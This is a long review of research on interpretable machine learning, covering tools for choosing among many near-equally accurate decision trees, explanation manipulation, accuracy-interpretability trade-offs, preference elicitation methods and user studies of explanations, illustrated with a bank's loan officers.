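*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring a set of decision trees and demonstrates it with 1,365 trees that predict reoffending. The tool displays the set as concentric rings, with the possible first questions in the inner ring, the questions that can follow in the next ring, and so on. Each question takes up more of the ring if more trees use it there. Users can click on a question to see only the trees that start with it, or filter by accuracy, depth and features. They can also compare several trees side by side and save their favourites with a comment explaining the choice.

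In the demonstration, all of the trees use prior crimes as a feature, and more than half start with a question about it. Filtering out trees that use age or sex leaves 33. A user therefore learns which trees are available and which requests no tree within the accuracy margin can meet. However, the user in the demonstration is fictional, and Wang and colleagues did not test the tool on people.

More recent tools focus on comparing models' performance. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) shows each model as a dot on a scatter plot. The axes might show accuracy on training and test data, and the colour might show the number of leaves. Another view fills the space between dots with estimated colours, which makes broad patterns easier to see, but these colours don't represent actual models. Five experts found the tool more intuitive than their usual numerical methods. Their most common complaint was that dots overlapped.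 The evaluation relied on their comments and did not measure whether they chose better models.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents ARSA ML, a dashboard for software that trains many kinds of models automatically. The dashboard plots the size of the set against the margin, which helps users choose a margin. It also shows how often the models disagree. One measure, ambiguity, is the share of cases where at least one model in the set contradicts the best one. If the bank's set had an ambiguity of 0.3, the choice of tree could change the decision for 30% of applicants.

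Officers would need to know which applicants the trees disagree about. *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff* (He and Shaposhnik, 2023) proposes training a small, readable model to predict where two other models disagree. Its output might be "the trees disagree about applicants with no missed payments who want more than $25,000". Officers would find this description easier to discuss than two complete trees, especially if they know that group of customers well.

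### Letting a system choose

A system can also choose from the set on the user's behalf. Rosenberger and colleagues tested this in the bike-rental experiment by giving 53 people a GAM chosen using their ratings and 55 people a random one. The 92 available GAMs varied in four settings, such as the maximum number of intervals in each curve (8, 16 or 256).

The system's weight for each option started with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Ratings above a cut-off counted as +1 and the rest as −1. The researchers had set the cut-off using a pilot study with 30 people. Because the system learned a weight for each option, it used a rating for one model to update its estimates for every model that shared an option with it. This made learning faster, but the system couldn't represent a preference for a combination, such as wanting detailed curves only when there are few interactions.

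To check that the ratings carried information, the researchers calculated

information gain = 1 − H(share of positive ratings)

for each person and option, where H is the measure of uncertainty used earlier for choosing questions. The gain is 1 if all of a person's ratings for an option have the same sign, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was above 0, but random ratings would also give a positive average, of about 0.22 with four ratings per option. The result is therefore weak evidence of real preferences, like the 44 different models that the 53 people ended up with.

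Personalisation had no significant effect on the overall quality of people's conclusions or on how they perceived their models. One of the 11 tests fell below the usual significance threshold. It found that the two groups' scores for using the business context had different distributions (p = 0.043), but a test that took the order of the scores into account found no significant difference (p = 0.162). The experiment was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. The 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 0.4 points out of 6, even if we cautiously count each person's five conclusions as one observation.

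The near-significant difference in perceived helpfulness (p = 0.053) probably favoured the *random* models. The test compares each person in one group with each person in the other, a total of 2,915 pairs. The first group gave the higher rating in the equivalent of 1,761 pairs, or 60%. The researchers don't state which group came first, but the same statistic for the conclusions fits their averages only if the random-model group came first.

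Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effect may be because the models were too similar in interpretability to make a difference, or because personalisation is not a decisive factor. The first explanation is plausible because every model kept the most predictive of only five features, so participants would have seen many of the same patterns whichever model they received.

The experiment can't really test the second explanation, because it doesn't show that people in the personalised group got models they preferred. They should have rated such models as more helpful, but they didn't, so the system may have failed to learn their preferences.

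A follow-up could give some participants the model they rated highest and others the one they rated lowest. If both groups did equally well, something about the models or the task probably kept preferences from affecting performance. If the first group did better, personalisation could help, and the problem would be how the system chose models.

### Too many trees

Rudin and colleagues say that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well. They cite TimberTrek, but its demonstrations used only 1,365 and 911 trees. At ten seconds per tree, an officer would need about 25 hours to look through the 8,955 near-best trees for Heloc.

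The bank could shorten the list by grouping trees that make the same predictions for all its past loans. Changing the order of the questions, such as asking about income before missed payments, can give a different tree with the same predictions. The bank could then use the score fitted to the officers' answers to pick the most readable tree from each group. The officers would make the final choice, so the score would no longer have to be exactly right, but a bad score could still exclude trees they would have liked.

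### Choosing what one already believes

People who can choose freely among models can also choose the explanation they want. Rudin and colleagues use loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO to show how much explanations can differ. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error by 18% for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, but by only 2% for logistic regression, a linear model. Scrambling the share of available credit that the applicant was using raised the error by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression. The two models were about equally accurate, so a lender could truthfully present either feature as the more important one by choosing the matching model.

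*X Hacking* (2024) gives the name "X-hacking" to searching for a model with acceptable accuracy that produces a desired explanation. Woźnica and colleagues measure the opportunity for this as

1 − (largest share of near-best models that agree that some feature is among the *k* most important).

A value of 0.6 means that even the most widely accepted feature is among the top *k* in only 40% of the models. Across 28 datasets, AutoGluon, a popular program for automatic training, usually scored close to 0 with small margins, while H2O, another popular program, scored much higher.

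The bank can sometimes manipulate the explanation even when the score is 0, although they suggest that nobody can. All the bank's trees might rely on missed payments while half of them also rely on age and the other half on income. The score would be 0 if missed payments were always among the top *k*, yet the bank could still choose whether age appeared in its explanation. Both studies used software to look for conflicting explanations, so they show that people could choose among explanations but not how often they do.

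Using prior knowledge to choose a tree can be reasonable. For example, an officer who rejects a tree that rewards missed payments is probably right. It becomes a problem if the officer picks a tree that relies on missed payments and then cites that tree as evidence that missed payments matter most. The bank can guard against this by writing down its requirements before anyone sees the trees and by reporting how many trees in the set use each feature.

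### Reusing the same test data

Picking from many trees can also make the chosen one look more accurate than it is. Suppose 1,000 trees would each predict correctly for 80% of future applicants, and the bank tests them all on the same 100 loans. If their mistakes were independent, the top-scoring tree would probably get about 92 right. Real trees make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but there would still be some.

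Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between a model's true error rate and its error rate on the available data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose true error rate is close to the best has a gap of at most

(2/(3*n*)) log(*N*/δ) + √((2σ²/*n*) log(*N*/δ)),

where *n* is the number of cases, *N* is the number of such models, and σ² is the largest variance of any one model's errors. The limit covers all these models at once, so it holds however the officers choose among them. For models with an error rate of around 20%, σ² is about 0.16. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 loans, the limit is 1.8 percentage points for 1,000 models and 2.9 for a billion. With only 100 loans, it is already 24 points for 1,000 models, which is too large to be useful.

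This matters less if the officers choose by readability without seeing the test results, because they can't then favour a tree for doing well on the test data by chance. If they sort the trees by test accuracy, or keep returning to the list after a disappointing result, they gradually make the test data part of the training data. The bank should therefore set aside some loans that play no part in building or browsing the set, and use them once, to test the tree the officers choose. With 1,000 such loans, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

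## How much accuracy does interpretability cost, and how much will people give up?

So far the bank's officers have mostly chosen between trees of similar accuracy. But a bank that insists on a readable tree may have to accept more mistakes than an unrestricted model would make. The bank can measure the number of extra mistakes on its data, but it has to ask people how many they would accept, because that depends on what they value.

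### When a restriction costs accuracy

Rudin argued in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that interpretable models often lose negligible accuracy on structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as income). Simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared it properly. An interpretable model also helps analysts notice errors in the data, and correcting these can raise accuracy. Large Rashomon sets (sets of models with near-best accuracy) support the argument because they are more likely to contain a simple model.

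*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the opposing view that more explainable models are less accurate, so people who need accuracy should use black boxes. Some results in earlier sections fit this view. Reducing a random forest from 24 medical features to five lowered its balanced accuracy by over seven percentage points, and participants who tuned explanations of pet pictures gave up as much as 2% of accuracy.

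Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why a trade-off may or may not appear. They don't try to define interpretability. They assume that someone has declared certain models interpretable, and that training must pick the one with the fewest mistakes on the available data. Standard statistical theory then splits the cost of the restriction into two parts:

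cost = (*b*ᵢ − *b*ₐ) + (*e*ᵢ − *e*ₐ).

Here *b* is the error rate of the best model in a class, and *e* is the extra error from having only limited data to find that model. The subscript *i* stands for the interpretable models and *a* for all models. The first bracket can't be negative, because every interpretable model is also in the larger class. The second is usually negative, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the past data by luck.

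Suppose the best possible model of any kind misclassifies 15% of the bank's applicants, and the best small decision tree misclassifies 17%. The table also includes invented figures for the error from limited data.

| Past loans | Any model | Small tree | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15% + 5% = 20% | 17% + 2% = 19% | −1 point |
| 50,000 | 15% + 0.5% = 15.5% | 17% + 0.2% = 17.2% | 1.7 points |

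Requiring a small tree makes the bank's predictions more accurate when it has 500 loans, but lowers accuracy by 1.7 points when it has 50,000. Rudin and the critics could therefore both be right, about different datasets, and a bank that found no loss of accuracy when it had few loans should measure again once it has many more. Good black-box methods also limit overfitting, so the small tree's advantage on small datasets will often be smaller than in this example.

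### What comparisons of real models found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification into two classes. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset.

The methods differed clearly in regression. Explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs built in many small steps, ranked highest. Symbolic regression, GAMs made from neural networks, and linear models with added squares and products of the features came next, ahead of decision trees and ordinary linear models. In classification, the boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, but the other five methods overlapped too much to rank. Dataset properties, such as size or how much the classes overlap, were almost no help in predicting which classifier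 would perform best. Predicting default is a classification task, so the bank has no general reason to expect a tree to do worse than other readable models, but it would have to try several on its own data.

These results give some evidence of how much accuracy is lost when a readable model is made simpler still, but not of how much is lost by choosing a readable model over a black box, because the comparison includes no black box. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression. A method that searches for the best small tree produced trees with far fewer nodes than standard training did, and they were only slightly less accurate. Symbolic regression, however, fell behind the other methods on larger datasets. Its formulas stayed very small however much data there was, and more training time didn't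 help, so the researchers suspect that its rule for choosing a formula penalises complexity too heavily. This is the pattern to expect, based on the bank's table, when a restriction stays fixed as the data grows.

Simplicity also took computing time. Searching for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as standard tree training, a slowdown the researchers call an "interpretability tax". The name is a little misleading, since the slowest method they timed in full was the neural-network GAM, probably because it trained without a graphics processor. They also stopped every final training run at 300 seconds. A bank that retrains once a year would hardly notice such delays, but they would matter in a search that trains new models while an officer waits.

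For a comparison with black boxes, the bank can look at *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), which studied two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could tutor up to a quarter of the students. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of the houses. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's highest-ranked quarter that were actually failing students or expensive houses. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, was the best black box.

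| Problem | Model | Accuracy | Correct in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Students | Decision tree | 82% | 58% |
| Houses | XGBoost | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

Using a readable model lowers accuracy by one percentage point on both problems if any type will do, but requiring a tree lowers it by seven points on the student problem. That is a large loss, since predicting that every student will pass is already 77% accurate. If the school gave its 261 tutoring places to the top quarter of a model's risk ranking, it would reach about 50 fewer failing students with the tree than with XGBoost or logistic regression.

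For houses, overall accuracy understates how much assessors lose by using a readable model. In the top quarter, the best readable model is 7 points behind XGBoost, which means almost 400 more wasted inspections out of 5,400. A bank whose staff review only the riskiest applications should therefore compare models on those applications rather than on overall accuracy.

Two choices about the data affect these figures. The student data included absences and failures from the year the models were predicting, which made the task easier for every model. Bell and colleagues also removed zip codes from the housing data, partly because they are closely correlated with race. Zip codes had been the most important features in early models, and the table doesn't reflect any accuracy lost by removing them.

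Bell and colleagues then tested the models on people, 168 from education and 168 from real estate. Each participant saw a random forest, with or without an explanation based on Shapley values, and either a decision tree or a linear regression. For every model, participants also saw which features were most important overall. They predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important feature.

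Black boxes and readable models did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. They were best at predicting the random forest's output. They were worst at naming the decision tree's most important feature, often because they picked the feature in its first question. Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no simple trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since a black box can be more accurate and easier to predict.

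This conclusion depends on a narrow test of understanding. Each person made only one prediction per model, and the list of important features may have been enough to make it. Someone who knows that past failures matter most can guess that a student with several will fail. The wording of the other task also confused some participants, who named the most important feature for the individual case instead of for the whole model. Neither task tested whether people could find a fault in a model. The original version of the bank's seven-node tree could approve an applicant because they had missed a payment. An officer could see this in a drawing of the tree, but not in a list of features.

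### What people say they would give up

People say they want interpretability when they don't have to give anything up for it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked representative samples in the US and the UK how important it was to understand AI systems in about 20 uses, from parole decisions to organising photos. The averages were 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. In another of their studies, the average stayed above 3.7 whether the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time.

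People answered differently when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. A representative US sample of 1,344 people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Their average response was 0.32 points towards accuracy. High stakes moved the average further towards accuracy, although people rating interpretability alone had considered it more important when the stakes were high.

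The preference for accuracy was weaker than this suggests. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the average was only a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, and many answers must have leaned towards interpretability. Stakes had a tiny effect when each participant saw only one level, and a larger effect in an earlier study where participants could compare high and low stakes. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning "mistakes" in their definition of accuracy may have made accuracy more appealing.

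A more basic problem is that the slider has no units. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however clear it is, so even someone who would give up five percentage points of accuracy for a readable model has good reason to lean towards accuracy. The bank therefore can't tell from these answers how many extra mistakes its applicants would accept.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time and more definite options. They organised two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four scenarios.

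| Scenario | Below expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Above expert accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke and kidney cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting organs. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted there was one best candidate and wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. Loan applicants are in a similar position, so recruitment is the better guide for the bank. However, the two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle option, while in Manchester the votes split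 evenly between all three.

The contrast between medicine and the other scenarios may partly reflect who gave evidence. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the others, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, rather than people it would assess.

A Danish health care survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), seems to contradict the juries. It used conjoint analysis with 1,027 people, who each made 12 choices between imaginary medical AI systems. The most important attribute was whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision, with 46.8% of the total weight. Explanation had 27.3% and performance only 6.6%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with average weights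 would have an 80% chance of preferring a system that was as explainable as a doctor but performed no better over one that performed significantly better but gave no explanation. Around 90% of the jurors had chosen the unexplained system.

The range of options probably accounts for much of the difference. Conjoint analysis measures an attribute's importance by

importance = (utility of its best level − utility of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all attributes).

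In the Danish survey, even the worst-performing system did at least as well as a doctor. The difference in average utility between the best and worst levels was 0.59 for performance and 1.94 for explanation, and these differences added up to 7.90 across all six attributes. If the survey had also offered systems worse than a doctor, and people had disliked them enough to widen the range for performance to 2.4, the total would have been 9.71, with performance getting 25% of the weight and explanation 20%. Ploug and colleagues left out such systems because hospitals were unlikely to adopt them, but they agree that including them would probably have changed the weights.

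The wording differed too. The survey described performance as "significantly better" or "somewhat better" without figures, so respondents couldn't tell how many patients a better system would save.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore. Explanation again had 28% of the weight, which suggests that this result is not peculiar to Denmark, but performance had about 9% and the doctor's responsibility only 31.5%. The options again included no system worse than a doctor, so the study can't show how much accuracy people would give up. In a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, accuracy had more weight than in Singapore, at 20.6%, but still less than explainability, at 26.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used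 AI before, with 16.0% for accuracy and 29.5% for explainability.

None of these surveys can show that a trade-off exists, because the researchers built it into the options or left respondents to imagine it. van der Veer and colleagues chose the accuracy of their three systems to give jurors clear choices, not to match real systems. Their result suggests that most jurors would choose accuracy over explanation if transplant services could not have both, but it doesn't show that the services have to choose. They point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, and suggest showing users the results of both side by side.

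Surveys that leave out accuracy can overstate people's preference for explainable AI. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI without being asked to give up anything for it.

### Finding one person's stopping point

The bank can avoid most of these problems by asking officers about trees it has trained. Each tree on the Pareto front has a known number of nodes and a measured number of mistakes, and an officer only has to say which of two trees they would rather use. The aim is to find the tree on the front that the officer would not trade for a larger one that makes fewer mistakes or a smaller one that makes more.

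Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this with as few comparisons as possible. Like the active learning described earlier, it updates its estimates of the person's utilities after each answer and uses them to choose the next pair.

The estimates usually come from a Gaussian process, which is hard to read. *DT-PBO* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a decision tree that sorts the options into groups and gives each group a utility. The person can then read the tree and check whether it describes their taste.

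To see how it works, take three models from the earlier example of a Pareto front: a tree with 3 nodes that makes 22 mistakes on 100 past loans, one with 7 nodes and 20 mistakes, and one with 15 nodes and 14 mistakes. An officer prefers the 7-node tree to both of the others, and the 15-node tree to the 3-node one. The method considers splitting the options at 5 nodes or at 11, the midpoints between neighbours, and rates each split by

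score = |(pairs with the winner above the split and the loser below) − (pairs with the loser above and the winner below)| / (number of pairs).

Splitting at 5 nodes puts the winner above and the loser below in two pairs and leaves the third pair together, so the score is 2/3. Splitting at 11 nodes puts one winner above and one below, so the score is 0. The method chooses the higher score and splits at 5. It then sets aside the two answers that this split accounts for and uses the remaining one, the preference for 7 nodes over 15, to split again at 11. This gives three groups: fewer than 5 nodes, 5 to 10 nodes, and 11 or more.

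Next, the method estimates a utility for each group. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

P = Φ((*u*_A − *u*_B) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the answers. This plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry formula. The utilities start from a normal distribution around 0, which works like the earlier penalty on large weights. With a standard deviation of 2 for this distribution and σ = 1, the three utilities come to about −1.2, 1.2 and 0. If the bank repeated the comparison between 7 and 15 nodes, the officer would have an estimated 81% chance of giving the same answer.

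As the earlier example showed, no weighted sum of nodes and mistakes would select the 7-node tree, so a weighted sum could not fit these answers. The officer may find any tree beyond a certain size hard to follow, and groups can represent that limit.

The method could equally have split the options by mistakes, at 21 and 17, because on a front with two objectives, trees with more nodes always make fewer mistakes. The officer's favourite group would then be "17 to 20 mistakes", which wrongly suggests that they would object to a tree that made only 16. This doesn't matter for choosing among these three trees. But if new data allowed a 7-node tree with 14 mistakes, splitting by mistakes would wrongly group it with the 15-node tree.

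The method chooses the next pair to maximize the expected utility of whichever option the person prefers. Suppose a 7-node tree has a utility of 1.0 and a 9-node tree has 0.9, with no uncertainty about either, so the better of the two has a utility of 1.0. A 13-node tree has an estimated utility of only 0.6, but with a standard deviation of 1. Pairing it with the 7-node tree raises the expected utility of the better option to 1.23, because the 13-node tree might turn out to be excellent and the officer can reject it if it isn't. The officer would therefore see the 13-node tree next. The earlier questions were chosen differently, to learn an officer's weights, and an answer about two trees the officer dislikes could reveal a lot about those weights but would help little in finding a favourite.

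Leenders and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. About 70% of the time, it identified a person's favourite in fewer than the nine questions that a knockout tournament would need. When the researchers held back some of the sushi and predicted preferences among them, the readable tree was right 88.8% of the time and the Gaussian process 89.5%, so interpretability reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point here. In simulations, the tree did worse than Gaussian processes when utility changed smoothly and better when it changed abruptly. It also can't yet handle a person who says two options are equally good. The sushi answers came from recorded rankings, which are always consistent, so real officers might need more questions.

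### When the front is too large to list

The bank can list every tree on a front with two objectives, but with four or five there may be far too many. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for this case. An evolutionary search first approximates the whole front. The person then answers a few comparisons, the method fits a tree of the kind described above, and the search continues with a bias towards the favourite group. The search keeps solutions on the Pareto front first, then those in preferred groups, then those that differ most from the rest. The method alternates between searching and asking four times, which takes 8 questions for two objectives and 12 for three.

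All the users were simulated. With two objectives, the method found a better solution for the user than an older tree-based method in all 25 comparisons, and generally did as well as one that used a Gaussian process. The older method learned only from the differences between solutions, so it couldn't represent someone like the bank's officer, for whom the value of avoiding a mistake depends on how large the tree already is.

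But an ordinary search that ignored preferences was even better at including the person's favourite among its results. A guided search can exclude the favourite if it narrows the region slightly wrongly. With four objectives, the best solution from the new method was typically 7% worse than the best from the ordinary search, compared with 76% for the Gaussian process and 131% for the older tree. The ordinary search leaves the person with many more solutions to look through, so guidance is useful when reviewing them all would take too long. If the only objectives are nodes and mistakes, the bank should compute the whole front and ask about the trees on it.

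Quadt and colleagues also applied their method to car design, aiming to minimise weight, deceleration in a crash and damage to the cabin. After 12 answers, the tree indicated that the simulated user preferred cars that weighed at least 1,676 kg. Among the best designs, heavier cars did better on the other objectives, so the tree used weight as a proxy for them, even though the user did not like weight. An officer who reads a tree like this could correct the mistake, but only if they know that it describes their choices among the best designs and not what they want in general.

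With two objectives, even simpler questions may be enough. If an officer's preference rises to a single peak along the front and then falls, comparing two neighbouring trees rules out the less preferred one and every tree beyond it. Three comparisons can then find the favourite among eight trees. But if each answer is only 80% reliable, all three will be right about half the time, so the bank should repeat the close comparisons.

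The bank also needs to know whether the differences in accuracy are real. On 100 past loans, the 7-node tree made two fewer mistakes than the 3-node tree. If the 3-node tree was wrong about six loans that the 7-node tree got right, and the 7-node tree was wrong about four that the 3-node tree got right, the standard error of that difference is about three mistakes, so the officer may be accepting four extra nodes for an improvement that doesn't exist. On 10,000 loans with the same pattern, the difference would be 200 mistakes with a standard error of about 32, and the officer could decide whether the improvement was worth four extra nodes.

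## Do people understand more with the models they prefer?

An officer who picks a tree from the Pareto front shows the bank which tree they would rather use. The bank also wants its officers to know what the tree will predict, notice when it is wrong and make good decisions about loans. Experiments that measured understanding or decisions suggest that the models people prefer often don't bring these benefits, so the bank may need to do more than optimise the score fitted to its officers' choices.

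### Simple models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple, visible models help people make predictions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment selling prices, most of them with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only which features it used. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction, with one exception, so nearly all the differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

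The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate|.

People who saw the formula with two features guessed the model's predictions best. The average error in these guesses differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But the people who saw this formula didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, although following it would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments. Between the groups with a model, the average error in people's own price estimates differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

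The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was surely too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. Those with the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical US levels, gave similar results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people in the first two experiments had also anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction.

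In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and warned half of the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't when there was no warning, but the two groups did about equally well when there was one. Anchoring on a guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. Distraction is plausible, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

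This is strong evidence against assuming that a model people can simulate will help them catch its errors. It is weaker evidence about preference, because nobody chose between the models. The participants were also lay people, and the harm appeared on only a few unusual apartments. Still, whichever tree the bank uses, it could easily use the same remedy by flagging unusual applications, such as a very large loan to someone with a low income.

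### Preferences that change with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people what they preferred. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and had help from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about six meals. It explained its answer by showing four similar meals for half of the pictures, and by listing the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

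In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. This simulatability test is the "proxy task" in the paper's title. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them were given both the AI's answers and its explanations.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
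| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The majority preference reversed when the task changed. People who judged the meals also trusted the ingredient lists more, but those lists made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that these people relied on the AI to avoid the effort of checking the lists, whereas people who had to predict its answer couldn't avoid studying the explanations.

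A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay more attention. So if the bank interviews officers while they try out a tree, they may express preferences they wouldn't have on a busy day.

The preferred explanation did not make people significantly less accurate overall. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the figures in the table work out to 73% correct judgments with ingredient lists and 74% with similar meals. The gap would be larger for an AI that made more mistakes. If the AI made very few, ingredient lists might lead to more correct judgments, although their three-point advantage when the AI was right could easily be due to chance.

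The participants also knew little about the task. Without the AI, 18 people were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Loan officers can draw on more knowledge to question a prediction, so the bank can't assume the same percentages apply to them.

### Favourite formats and empty explanations

The most popular explanation format in a group isn't necessarily the best one for each person. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained clues that participants had learned to recognise, such as a reference to the weather.

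Across the group, preference and performance partly agreed. People liked sentences best, and accepted less bad advice with them than with highlighted pictures. They liked decision trees least and took longest to read them, but were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them. When the researchers grouped people by favourite format, they found no sign that people did best with the one they favoured. With only 30 people, this is weak evidence that individual preferences don't matter, but it doesn't support using preferences as a substitute for measuring performance. In the bike rental experiment, personalised GAMs also did not significantly improve people's conclusions.

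In the retirement experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, useful and empty explanations satisfied people equally. The wording of the question affected how closely people's ratings tracked their test errors. Satisfaction with the assistant, measured by statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", had almost no correlation with errors (−0.07), while ratings of how much the explanations had helped people understand had a stronger one (−0.32). But the ratings of helpfulness also did not differ significantly between useful and empty explanations, so the bank couldn't rely on them to reject an empty one.

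People's impressions were more accurate in a study of explanation order. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, asked 122 people to write about four offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service. Software estimated which kinds of information each person mentioned and how prominently. The researchers used these estimates to order six fixed sentences explaining why a new activity, such as a concert, suited the reader. For comparison, people also saw orders based on another participant's writing, on the average of all other participants, and on a language model's use of their own profile.

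| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Strongest rating of own understanding | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own writing | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| A language model using the reader's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Here, a system that optimised people's ratings of their own understanding would have chosen the most effective order, but one that optimised acceptance would not, since the differences in acceptance were not significant and slightly favoured other orders. Munduku and Negre also cite a 2012 study by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations raised satisfaction but led to less effective decisions.

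A gain of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read at their own pace, so the result needs replication. People answered after the explanation had disappeared, so the test also measured memory. The researchers inferred the order from people's writing instead of asking which order they preferred, and had no comparison group that got its preferred order. The study supports personalisation based on how people use information, but doesn't show that giving them what they ask for would work as well.

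### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would already need to know how the model works. People's approval of an explanation measures its plausibility. The scale in the study of pet pictures also measured plausibility, since it gave higher scores to explanations that coloured the animal.

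Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the others, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A bank might use them to spot likely errors, but it couldn't honestly give them to a rejected applicant as the reasons for the decision.

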